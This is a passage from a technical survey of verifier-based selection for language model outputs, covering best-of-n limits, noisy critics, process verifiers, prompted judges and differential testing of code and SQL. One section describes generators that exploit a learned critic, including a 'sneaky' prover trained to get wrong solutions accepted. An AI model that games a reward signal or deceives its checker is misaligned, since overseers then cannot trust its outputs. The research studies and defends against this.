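They also tried to detect when to stop sampling. Their system fits two overlapping bell curves to the scores seen so far, treats the one with the higher mean as the scores of correct answers, and stops once the number of candidates passes the estimated n*. It always draws at least 32 candidates. With the reward model that suffered most from falling accuracy, this method beat ordinary best-of-n in the cases where accuracy fell, and used fewer samples. It did not improve accuracy where more candidates kept helping. Assuming that correct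 answers have the higher mean score seems reasonable for a decent critic, but this will fail on questions where the critic scores wrong answers higher on average.

### Coverage and error curves

Three theoretical papers from 2025 connect these limits to the generator and the critic more generally. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the critic's ROC curve, which plots the true accept rate against the false accept rate as the acceptance threshold changes. A threshold that accepts nearly everything is at the top right of the plot, and a very strict one is near the bottom left.

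For large n, only the strict end matters. Let m be the slope of the curve there, which compares how often correct and wrong candidates pass the strictest thresholds. If m is 9, a correct candidate is nine times as likely to pass as a wrong one. Accuracy then approaches

mp / (mp + 1 − p).

With p = 0.3, a slope of 9 gives 79%, a slope of 1 gives 30% (the same as the generator alone), and a slope of 0.5 gives 18%. In the three-bin example, m and p are both 0.5, and the formula gives 33%, the value that accuracy was approaching.

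The early gains depend on the opposite end of the ROC curve, where the critic only weeds out the most obvious failures. A critic may do well at one end of the curve and badly at the other. Dorner and colleagues prove that we can infer almost nothing about the limit of accuracy on a question from the accuracy up to some number of samples. Even if the ROC curve has the usual shape, bending steadily downwards, a system that is still improving might gain nothing more or might reach 100%. In one of their GSM8K examples, accuracy was similar with different critics at first and then diverged.

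Forecasts can be more accurate if they use the critic's error rates as well as the accuracy curve. Using a simulated critic and 32 labelled samples per problem, Iyengar predicted selected accuracy in pools of up to 8,192 with an average error of 1.9 points, compared with 7.6 for a curve that extended the early trend. But the simple curve was more accurate for highest-score selection on SWE-bench Verified, with an error of 1.6 points against 3.3. Changing only the assumed shape of the extreme scores turned a five-point overestimate into a seven-point underestimate, which is also a reason to be careful with Yano and colleagues' bell curves.

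Dorner and colleagues also compare best-of-n with rejection sampling, which draws candidates one at a time until one scores above a threshold. Both approach the same limit in accuracy, but under fairly weak assumptions rejection sampling is more accurate for the same average number of samples. It is less convenient, because it can't easily generate candidates in parallel and the threshold controls the number of samples only indirectly.

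*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) adds a limit on how far the system's answers may depart from the generator's usual output. The departure, C, is the ratio of an answer's probability under the system to its probability under the generator, averaged over the system's answers. If the generator is correct with probability p, a perfect selector that returns only its correct answers has C = 1/p, which is about 3.3 when p is 30% and 100 when p is 1%.

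When the permitted C is small, even the best allowed system must often return wrong answers. Loosening the limit at first widens the gap between that ideal and a system with an imperfect critic, because the ideal improves faster. After that the gap may narrow if the critic is good enough, and then it stops changing. For a system that returns the first accepted candidate, the final gap is

(1 − p) × [1 − (p/s)(t − f)].

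The earlier example gives 0.7 × [1 − (0.30/0.34) × 0.8], or about 21%, the distance from the 79% ceiling to perfect accuracy. Mukherjee and colleagues emphasise the difference t − f, but s matters too. A critic with t = 0.8 and f = 0 has the same difference as one with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, but the first critic's final gap is zero.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure the critic by its average squared error, ε², over the generator's answers. They prove that in the worst case every selection method falls short of the best possible expected score by at least

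¼ × √(C × ε²).

If only 1% of samples are correct, C is 100 for a perfect selector, and a squared error of 0.01 can lower accuracy by 25 percentage points. This is possible because the average error can be small even when the errors on the rare answers that matter are large. The bound describes the worst case, so an actual critic may do much better.

Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-n can get worse once n passes a critical value, and they propose an alternative that doesn't. Their method still favours high-scoring answers but limits how heavily it can favour those the generator rarely gives. On GSM8K with one public reward model, best-of-n accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, while accuracy with their method rose and levelled off.

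### Selecting with flipped verdicts

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, directly measured the harm done by random critic errors. OLMo-2, a one-billion-parameter model, wrote 32 answers to each of 512 GSM8K questions. As a perfect critic, Hou used a program that compares final answers with the reference, then reversed a random share of its verdicts.

| Critic | Best-of-32 accuracy (%) | Share of the possible gain kept |
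|---|---|---|
| No verdicts flipped | 77.2 | 100% |
| 10% flipped | 53.1 | 57% |
| 30% flipped | 28.7 | 14% |
| 50% flipped | 21.1 | About 0 |
| Checks only the answer's format | 21.3 | About 1% |

A single answer was right 20.9% of the time, and a majority vote without a critic 45.5%. The critic that was 90% accurate beat the vote, but the one that was 70% accurate did much worse.

Hou attributes the loss to the top candidates' scores being so close that a small error changes the winner. That explanation doesn't fit a critic with pass-or-fail verdicts very well. The precision ceiling is a simpler explanation, because on hard questions the wrongly accepted answers outnumber the correct ones. Flipping 10% of verdicts gives t = 0.9 and f = 0.1. If every question had the average success rate of 20.9%, the ceiling would be 70% with 10% of verdicts flipped and 38% with 30% flipped. The measured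 results are 17 and 9 points lower, as expected if some questions are much harder than others.

### Stronger generators and fixed checks

The analysis so far has held the generator fixed. A better one raises p and therefore the precision ceiling, but it may also raise the false accept rate. Iyengar examined programs that 17 models wrote for HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, using a larger test suite, HumanEval+, to identify the wrong programs and then counting how many of those passed the original tests. The false accept rate ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, to 31% for GPT-4o, and rose closely with the models' accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.97). The pattern was nearly as strong for ten models on MBPP, another set of short coding problems.

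A likely reason is that a weak model's wrong programs often fail on every input, while a strong model's wrong programs fail only in unusual cases that a short test suite leaves out.

This doesn't mean that the stronger model's final answers are worse. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and that the tests accept every correct program. With the two false accept rates above, the ceiling is 88% for the weak model and 97% for the strong one. The strong model makes so few errors that accepting 31% of them lowers its ceiling only slightly. But a developer who had measured the false accept rate on the weak model would expect the strong model's ceiling to be 99.8%, and so would expect a failure rate of 0.2% instead of 3%.

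For critics that give scores, the effect was easier to remove. Iyengar used 19 reward models to score wrong answers on MATH-500 from two Llama models, with eight billion and 70 billion parameters. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. After Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only nine of the 19 did, which is what chance would give. The larger model's answers had higher scores whether they were right or wrong.

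A uniform shift like this doesn't change the ranking within one generator's pool, but it affects any gate with a fixed cutoff. It could also matter when a pool mixes candidates from two generators, because the stronger one's wrong answers would get the same boost as its correct ones. The comparison covers only two generators from one family, so resetting the threshold may not work as well for others. A pass-or-fail test suite has no threshold to reset, so the only remedy is better tests.

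A developer with a fixed budget may also have to choose between a stronger generator and more candidates. In Iyengar's MATH experiments, one sample from the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 cost about as much as eight from the 8-billion-parameter model. A budget of four samples from the smaller model was therefore too small for even one from the larger, while three samples from the smaller model, with a simulated critic, reached 36%. With large budgets, always using the stronger model was nearly optimal. On CodeContests, with real tests as the critic, the same rule came within about a point of the best choice on average.

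### Training the generator against the critic

A critic's scores can also serve as rewards for training the generator. When the critic is used only for selection, a wrong answer that it scores highly does harm only if the generator happens to produce it. Training on the scores makes high-scoring answers more common, including the wrong ones. In the three-bin example, high-scoring candidates make up 3% of the generator's output. Training could raise that share to more than half, even though two thirds of those candidates are wrong.

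Hou's experiment seems at first to show the opposite. Hou used the same degraded critics to reward OLMo-2 during training, then tested single answers with the exact checker. Training with exact rewards raised accuracy from 18.3% to 44.4%. With 10% of verdicts flipped, two runs reached 42.1% and 45.9%, which is 91% and 106% of that gain, whereas selection had kept only 57%. With 30% flipped, the runs kept 61% and 83%, though these were measured on different questions and earlier in training.

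Random errors in rewards, like those in a critic's training labels, narrow the average gap between right and wrong answers without reversing it. They largely average out over training, which compares eight answers to each of 32 questions at each of 80 steps and makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. Training also rescales the rewards within each group of eight. Hou says that this exactly cancels the expected effect of the flipped rewards, but rescaling can only undo a change that affects all the rewards in the same way, and individual flips don't. Selection makes only one decision per question, so errors can't average out there.

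The model also could not exploit the flips, because Hou generated them by applying a scrambling function to each answer's text, so no recognisable feature of an answer predicts whether its verdict will be reversed. A learned critic's mistakes usually follow patterns. The format-only reward is an extreme case. It measured only format, so the model learned to produce the right format 97% of the time, but training with it kept only 30% and 16% of the gain.

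There is also a theoretical reason to be cautious about the 10% result. Dorner and colleagues show that the optimal policy for a regularised training objective approaches the output of rejection sampling as the penalty for deviating from the original generator shrinks to zero. Fully optimised training on an accept-or-reject reward should therefore have the same precision ceiling as selection. The experiment stopped far short of that limit, training a small model for eighty steps, with one run for the exact reward and two for each flipped reward.

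Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained generators against learned critics, using models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics. In one experiment, the critic's score was the only reward. The generator's accuracy eventually collapsed, and they ended each round when it fell below 20%. They then added correct and wrong solutions from throughout the failed run to the critic's data, trained the critic again, and started another round. Accuracy generally took more steps to fall below 20% with each new critic. With some of the larger critics, it stayed above that threshold for all 8,000 steps they ran.

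Their main method also uses the known answers. The generator earns a reward for convincing the critic with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and with wrong solutions in its "sneaky" role. The critic then learns from both kinds. After the initial round, none of three separately trained attackers could defeat a critic one hundredth the size of the generator within 8,000 steps. A critic one thousandth the size remained vulnerable until the fourth round.

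To test how well the critic selects solutions, Kirchner and colleagues built pools in which exactly half the solutions were correct, so that a better generator couldn't raise the score by supplying more correct ones. The critic's top choice was correct more often in later rounds. But each round's critic judged solutions from that round's generator, so the improvement may come partly from solutions becoming easier to judge.

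They also trained a generator only for correct final answers, without a critic. Its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people who had 45 seconds to check each one made more mistakes than they had with the original model's solutions. The game's helpful generator was less accurate than this one, but its solutions stayed about as easy to check as the original model's.

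## Critics compared with votes, step checks, judges and executed programs

The methods for choosing among candidates use different evidence, and not all of them suit every task.

| Selector | Evidence | What it needs | Cost beyond generating the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | How often each answer appears | Answers that a program can match, such as numbers or query results | Almost none |
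| Outcome verifier | The whole answer | Training answers labelled correct or wrong | One critic run per candidate |
| Process verifier | Each step of the answer | Answers that divide into steps, and training labels for the steps | One critic run per candidate, plus the step labels |
| Prompted judge | A general model's opinion | A capable language model | One or more model calls per candidate |
| Executed code | What the candidate does when it runs | Candidates that run, and inputs to run them on | Running the code and finding good inputs |

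Voting is hard to use for written proofs or software changes because two correct answers rarely match. Process verifiers often need a large model of their own. *TrajSelector* (2025) puts the usual size at about seven billion parameters, close to that of the generator, and uses a critic with 0.6 billion instead. Iyengar assumes that one judge call takes as much compute as generating one answer, so nine calls per candidate would multiply the compute for each candidate by ten.

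### Votes that use a critic's scores

Weighted voting adds up the critic's scores for all candidates with the same answer and returns the answer with the highest total. Alternatively, only the critic's top-ranked candidates vote, with one vote each.

Suppose a generator writes eight solutions to a problem and they reach three different answers:

| Answer | Critic's scores | Votes | Highest score | Total score | Votes among the top three |
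|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.35, 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 | 4 | 0.35 | 1.10 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 | 3 | 0.80 | 2.10 | 2 |
| 30 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |

Plain voting returns 12, choosing the highest-scoring candidate returns 30, and weighted voting returns 15. A vote among the three highest-scoring candidates also returns 15. Limiting the vote to the top candidate is the same as choosing the highest score, and including all eight is the same as plain voting.

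Weighted voting depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. Raising every score to the fourth power keeps the candidates in the same order, but the answer 30 would then beat 15 by 0.81 to 0.78. If a critic gives every candidate nearly the same score, weighted voting is almost the same as plain voting.

Cobbe and colleagues found that as they sampled more solutions per problem, it helped to include more of the top-scoring ones in a vote on the answer. With 100 solutions, a vote among the top three to five worked best, and with 3,200, a vote among about the top 30 did. When they returned only the highest-scoring solution, accuracy started to fall beyond 400 solutions. A vote among the top 30 offers some protection because one wrong solution with an extreme score can't win unless others near the top share its answer.

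### Outcome and process verifiers

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) compared these two critics, both trained from GPT-4, on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. People labelled each step of 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and the process verifier learned to predict these 800,000 labels. It scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct, so one doubtful step lowers the whole score. For example, a solution with four steps at 0.99 and one at 0.30 scores 0.29.

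For each of 500 test problems, the generator wrote 1,860 solutions. The process verifier's top choice was correct on 78.2% of the problems, the outcome verifier's on 72.4%, and the majority vote on 69.6%. The process verifier's lead grew with the number of solutions per problem. Weighting the votes by the process verifier's scores did not noticeably improve the results.

Lightman and colleagues also tried recent exams, with 100 solutions per question:

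| Exam | Questions | Outcome verifier (%) | Process verifier (%) | Majority vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9 | 86.7 | 80.0 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9 | 80.0 | 71.7 |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8 | 86.7 | 82.2 |
| AMC10/12 (mathematics competitions) | 84 | 49.1 | 53.2 | 32.8 |

The outcome verifier did worse than the vote on all three AP exams. Its higher overall score (63.8% against 61.3%) came entirely from the competition problems.

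The two verifiers were trained on different solutions, which partly confounds the main comparison. The outcome verifier's training set was about ten times as large and was sampled at random. For the process verifier, the researchers mostly picked wrong solutions that an earlier version had scored highly, because they expected it to learn the most from these.

Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller verifiers on identical solutions, using the large process verifier in place of human labellers. Verifiers trained on step labels again selected solutions clearly better than those trained on outcome labels. Among the outcome verifiers, the one trained on the large verifier's overall judgment of each solution beat the one trained on final-answer checks. The researchers attribute this to solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning, which a final-answer check labels as correct.

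### What later studies changed

Human step labels are expensive, so researchers have looked for automatic ones. In one common method, a language model completes the solution several times from the end of each step, and the step counts as correct if any completion reaches the right answer. With eight completions per step, labelling a ten-step solution takes 80 completions.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, labelled solutions to about 500,000 problems this way. In their first trials, they averaged results over seven benchmarks, with eight candidates per question:

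| Selector | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 66.2 |
| Process verifier, automatic labels | 65.5 |
| Process verifier, Lightman and colleagues' human labels | 64.9 |
| Perfect choice (oracle accuracy) | 74.7 |

Neither process verifier beat the vote, although perfect selection would have scored 8.5 points higher than the vote. The verifier trained on human labels was much better than the other at finding the first wrong step in a solution (F1 of 56.5 against 40.2), but slightly worse at selecting solutions.

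The automatic labels depend on whether a model reaches the right answer after a step, which can differ from whether the step is correct. A model can recover from a wrong step or make a new mistake after a correct one. The labels are therefore poor for locating errors but fairly good for predicting whether the final answer is right, which is what selection requires. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that many existing process verifiers gave their lowest step score to the final answer, so these critics were partly working as outcome verifiers.

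These researchers' team, Qwen, later kept only the solutions where the automatic labels and a prompted judge agreed on where the error was. This removed about 60% of the data and made the verifier much better at finding errors than training on automatic labels alone, but selection accuracy hardly changed.

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared outcome and process verifiers, each in two versions, one that only gave scores and one that first wrote out a check. On mathematics with human step labels, they found, as earlier work had, that process verifiers beat outcome verifiers when both only gave scores, and that writing out a check helped.

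The ranking changed on MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, including law and health. The two critics that only gave scores did about equally well. The outcome verifier that wrote out its checks was the most reliable overall, while the process verifier that also wrote out its checks fell behind.

Lee and colleagues offer several explanations, one of which is that a process verifier's errors accumulate over long solutions. If the verifier has an independent 2% chance of wrongly rejecting each correct step, it will accept a correct ten-step solution 82% of the time but a correct 50-step solution only 36% of the time. The generator also sometimes makes a mistake in a long solution and later corrects it. A verifier that stops at the first mistake will reject such a solution even if its final answer is right.

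The step labels for MMLU-Pro were another problem, because a language model had supplied them. When Lee and colleagues deliberately added errors to the step labels in mathematics, performance fell most for the process verifier that only gave scores. The process verifier that wrote out checks had a different problem, because its training set included only checks whose step verdicts matched the labels up to the first error. Long solutions offer more chances for a mismatch, so this filtering shifted the training data towards short solutions. The filter left 94,156 checks, compared with 171,780 for the outcome verifier.

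Process verifiers can work outside mathematics. *ContextPRM* (2025) reports consistent gains in other subjects after training a critic to judge whether each step follows from the context. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that, with eight candidates per logical reasoning problem, a process verifier beat majority vote on average but fell well short of the oracle.

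One of the original arguments for step labels has also weakened. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check the reasoning in solutions to MATH-500. Right answers with invalid reasoning and wrong answers with valid reasoning were both extremely rare for all the models it tested. Final-answer labels should therefore be a fairly reliable guide to whether the reasoning is valid on that benchmark. They may be less reliable on multiple-choice questions, where a guess is often right.

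Outcome and process labels can also be combined. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) averages results on MATH-500 over six generators and pools of eight to 128 candidates. Adding outcome labels to an existing process verifier raised accuracy from 72.1% to 73.4%, and a new way of combining the labels reached 74.4%. That was slightly better than the Qwen team's released verifier, which was trained on far more step labels. The choice between outcome and process labels now seems to matter less than it did in 2023, and label quality seems to matter more.

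### Asking judges repeatedly

Iyengar compared Weaver with eight prompted judges on 100 answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to each of 500 MATH-500 problems and 646 GPQA questions. Choosing the answer with the highest Weaver score beat the judges on MATH-500 (86% to 93% against about 81%) but did worse than one judge call per answer on GPQA (about 43% against 46% to 49%), so a good result on one benchmark is a poor guide to another. The comparison doesn't show whether the critics or the selection rule caused these differences, because the judge-based system picked at random among accepted answers, whereas Weaver picked the highest-scoring one.

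Iyengar then tested whether more judge calls would help. Each call went to one of the eight judges at random, and the system accepted an answer if most calls accepted it. With 64 candidates per question, going from one call to nine raised accuracy on GPQA by 4.8 percentage points. The gain was 3.3 points with 16 candidates and 1.2 with four. On MATH-500, accuracy changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points.

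Taking the majority of several calls to randomly chosen judges reduces errors that only a few judges make but reinforces those that most of them share. If two of the eight judges accept a wrong answer, one random call accepts it 25% of the time, and a majority of nine calls accepts it 5% of the time. If six of the eight accept it, using a majority of nine raises the chance of acceptance from 75% to 95%.

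Shared errors were common on MATH-500, where at least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the 11,015 wrong answers.

| | Wrong answers accepted, nine calls relative to one | Correct answers accepted, nine calls relative to one |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | × 1.052 (50.7% to 53.4%) | × 1.026 (93.1% to 95.5%) |
| GPQA | × 0.75 | × 1.07 |

The precision ceiling for a question rises only if the acceptance rate for correct answers grows by a larger factor than the rate for wrong ones. Nine calls raised the ceiling on 86% of GPQA questions, and the average ceiling rose from 56.9% to 63.8%. On MATH-500, nine calls lowered the ceiling on 61% of problems, although the average stayed at about 72%.

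Even on GPQA, always making nine calls was a poor use of a fixed budget, because the same money could pay for more candidates. Averaged over a range of budgets, always making nine calls scored 3.84 points below the best allocation, and always making one call scored 2.58 points below it. On MATH-500, always making one call scored within 0.10 points of the best allocation.

### Overriding a vote on competition problems

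Ma and Zhang compared three sources of evidence for changing a majority vote. They used 150 questions, 30 from each of five mathematics contests held in 2025 and 2026, and three open models: an eight-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 (R1-8B), gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B. Each model wrote 16 solutions per question. The vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one solution had the correct answer in 87.7%, so choosing a different solution from the 16 could have raised accuracy by at most 9.3 percentage points.

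The system then collected eight further answers. These came from the same model reasoning through the problem again, the same model writing programs to compute the answer, or a second model solving the problem. A new answer replaced the voted answer only if at least five of the eight agreed on it, and Ma and Zhang also tried stricter thresholds. All three methods can find answers missing from the original 16, so the 9.3-point limit doesn't apply to them.

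| Source of the eight answers | Fixes per 100 cases, five agreeing | Wrong overrides per 100 cases, five agreeing | Net change, five agreeing (points) | Six | Seven | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, more reasoning | 0.7–0.8 | 0–0.1 | +0.74 | +0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Same model, executed programs | 2.8 | 0.7 | +2.15 | +2.59 | +2.52 | +1.70 |
| A more accurate second model | 9.0 | 0.4 | +8.59 | +5.03 | +3.19 | +0.30 |
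| A less accurate second model | About 1.2 | About 2.4 | −1.19 | −0.67 | +0.22 | +0.52 |

(The fixes and wrong overrides for more reasoning and for the less accurate model are estimates from the published override rates.)

More reasoning by the same model helped little because, when the vote was wrong, the new solutions rarely agreed on a different answer. In 60% of those cases, no answer appeared in five or more of the eight new solutions. In another 31%, at least five gave the same wrong answer as the vote. The programs agreed with the wrong vote in only 11% of cases and overrode it in 20%. Their main weakness was that fewer than five of the eight programs produced a usable answer in 29% of cases.

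A smaller test suggests that running the programs mattered. Ma and Zhang took programs written by gpt-oss-20b and prompted the model to predict their outputs instead of running them. The predictions led to no overrides on the test questions, while running the same programs raised accuracy by 3.3 points. However, the overrides from running the programs came from only five distinct questions.

They also tested prompted judges. When the generator judged each of its own five leading answers four times, requiring unanimous verdicts gained only 0.1 points. When the larger gpt-oss-120b chose among R1-8B's leading answers, accuracy rose by 4.9 points on the test questions but fell by 1.1 on the development questions. On DisasterBench, a judge did worse than the vote. Together, these results give little reason to expect a judge to improve on a vote reliably.

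The large gain from a more accurate second model raises the question of why a system should start with the weaker one. Ma and Zhang therefore compared each combination with the stronger model alone:

| Models | Weaker model's vote, 16 answers (%) | Combined, five agreeing (%) | Stronger model's vote, 8 answers (%) | Stronger model's vote, 16 answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B, then gpt-oss-20b | 69.6 | 76.7 | 78.0 | 81.3 |
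| R1-8B, then Qwen3-30B | 69.6 | 83.6 | 84.0 | 84.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b, then Qwen3-30B | 81.3 | 86.0 | 84.0 | 84.2 |

The eight-answer votes use the same eight answers that the combined system had already collected. For both pairs with R1-8B, counting those eight alone was more accurate than adding R1-8B's 16, and it cost less. The third pair scored 1.8 points higher than Qwen3-30B alone, but the 95% interval includes zero (−0.7 to +4.4). On this evidence, a developer who can afford the stronger model has little reason to use it only to correct a weaker one.

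### Finding inputs on which candidates differ

Two SQL queries may give different results on a database that is far too large for a language model to read. In *Data-aware candidate selection in NL2SQL translation via small separating instances*, Kikot, Shulgin and Xu (2026) look for a few rows of the real database on which the queries still give different results. A language model then answers the question from those rows, without using either query. If its answer matches the result of exactly one query, that query wins the comparison.

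One BIRD question asks how many accounts with a certain type of statement are in the East Bohemia region. Two candidate queries differ only in whether they search for "East Bohemia" or "east Bohemia". The database uses the second spelling, so the first query counts no accounts. The system extracts one matching account and its district. The model counts one account, which matches the second query's result, so the system selects that query. A critic that saw only the question and the two queries would probably prefer the wrong one, because its spelling matches the question's.

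To find the rows, the system uses a database extension that records which rows contributed to each result. It picks a few of these rows at random and checks whether the queries still return different results on them, trying up to 42 times. This worked for 95% of the pairs in the largest pools. When there are more than two distinct results, the system compares every pair once. A win earns one point and a draw half a point, and the system uses the vote to break a tie for first place.

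The language model is the weakest part. In one example, only one of two women owned a credit card, but the model listed both in 35% of attempts with one data format and 23% with another. Kikot and colleagues therefore query it three times and take the majority answer.

They tested the method on BIRD questions where the candidates disagreed and at least one was correct. With two candidates, it clearly beat the other selectors. A vote can't choose between two different results, because each gets one vote. With five or more candidates, the method matched the vote and did worse than DeepEye-SQL, a selector that also uses agreement between candidates. The software could handle only 67% to 74% of the eligible questions, so the results may not hold for the more complicated queries it left out.

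Competitive programming has a similar problem. A test usually needs an input and the correct output, but finding the output can be as hard as solving the programming task. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that needs only the inputs. It runs every candidate program on each input, groups the programs by output, and gives a point to every program in the largest group. It then selects the program with the most points.

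Correct and faulty programs often give the same output on random inputs. The researchers trained a language model to search for inputs on which their outputs differ. The model receives the problem and two candidate programs, can run them any number of times, and writes code that generates an input. The researchers first trained it on about 60,000 successful searches by a larger model. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 if the programs gave different outputs, 0 if the outputs matched, and −1 if the input broke the problem's rules.

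The table shows accuracy with 64 programs per problem from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. The methods that run code had 512 tests or inputs per problem.

| Selector | USACO (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | OJBench (%) | ICPC-Eval (%) | CodeForces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random program | 62.8 | 66.2 | 28.9 | 16.6 | 33.2 |
| Reward model, highest score | 61.9 | 68.0 | 29.3 | 13.6 | 32.8 |
| Generated tests with outputs (CodeT) | 69.8 | 70.5 | 32.1 | 21.3 | 40.1 |
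| Random inputs | 70.2 | 70.4 | 34.1 | 22.2 | 40.1 |
| Inputs from the trained model | 74.5 | 73.7 | 34.9 | 25.8 | 46.4 |

The reward model did worse than a random pick on three of the five benchmarks, and on four with a larger generator. It was a general-purpose model with eight billion parameters, so a critic trained on competition programs might do much better. The trained model's inputs gave the best results on all five benchmarks with both generators.

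The same number of inputs can take different amounts of compute. A short program can produce many random inputs, but the trained model runs a separate search for each of its 512, with several rounds of running code. Fewer inputs may be enough, since with the larger generator, 64 inputs gave 82.4% on LiveCodeBench and 512 gave 82.9%. Training also helped, as the same-sized model without it reached 78.8% with 64 inputs.

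When two programs give different outputs for the same input, that difference doesn't show which program is right. Ma and colleagues decide by a vote over outputs, so a mistake shared by most of the programs can still win. Kikot and colleagues instead use a language model to interpret the question, which can favour a correct query even when it is the only one, but adds the model's own errors.

Both methods also exposed faults in the benchmarks. One BIRD question asks for the full names of demigod superheroes, and the reference answer includes a dash, which the database uses for a missing name. In competitive programming, the trained model found an input on which two programs that had passed every official test returned different answers, 159 and 167. The program that returned 167 broke one of the problem's rules, so the benchmark had counted a wrong program as correct.
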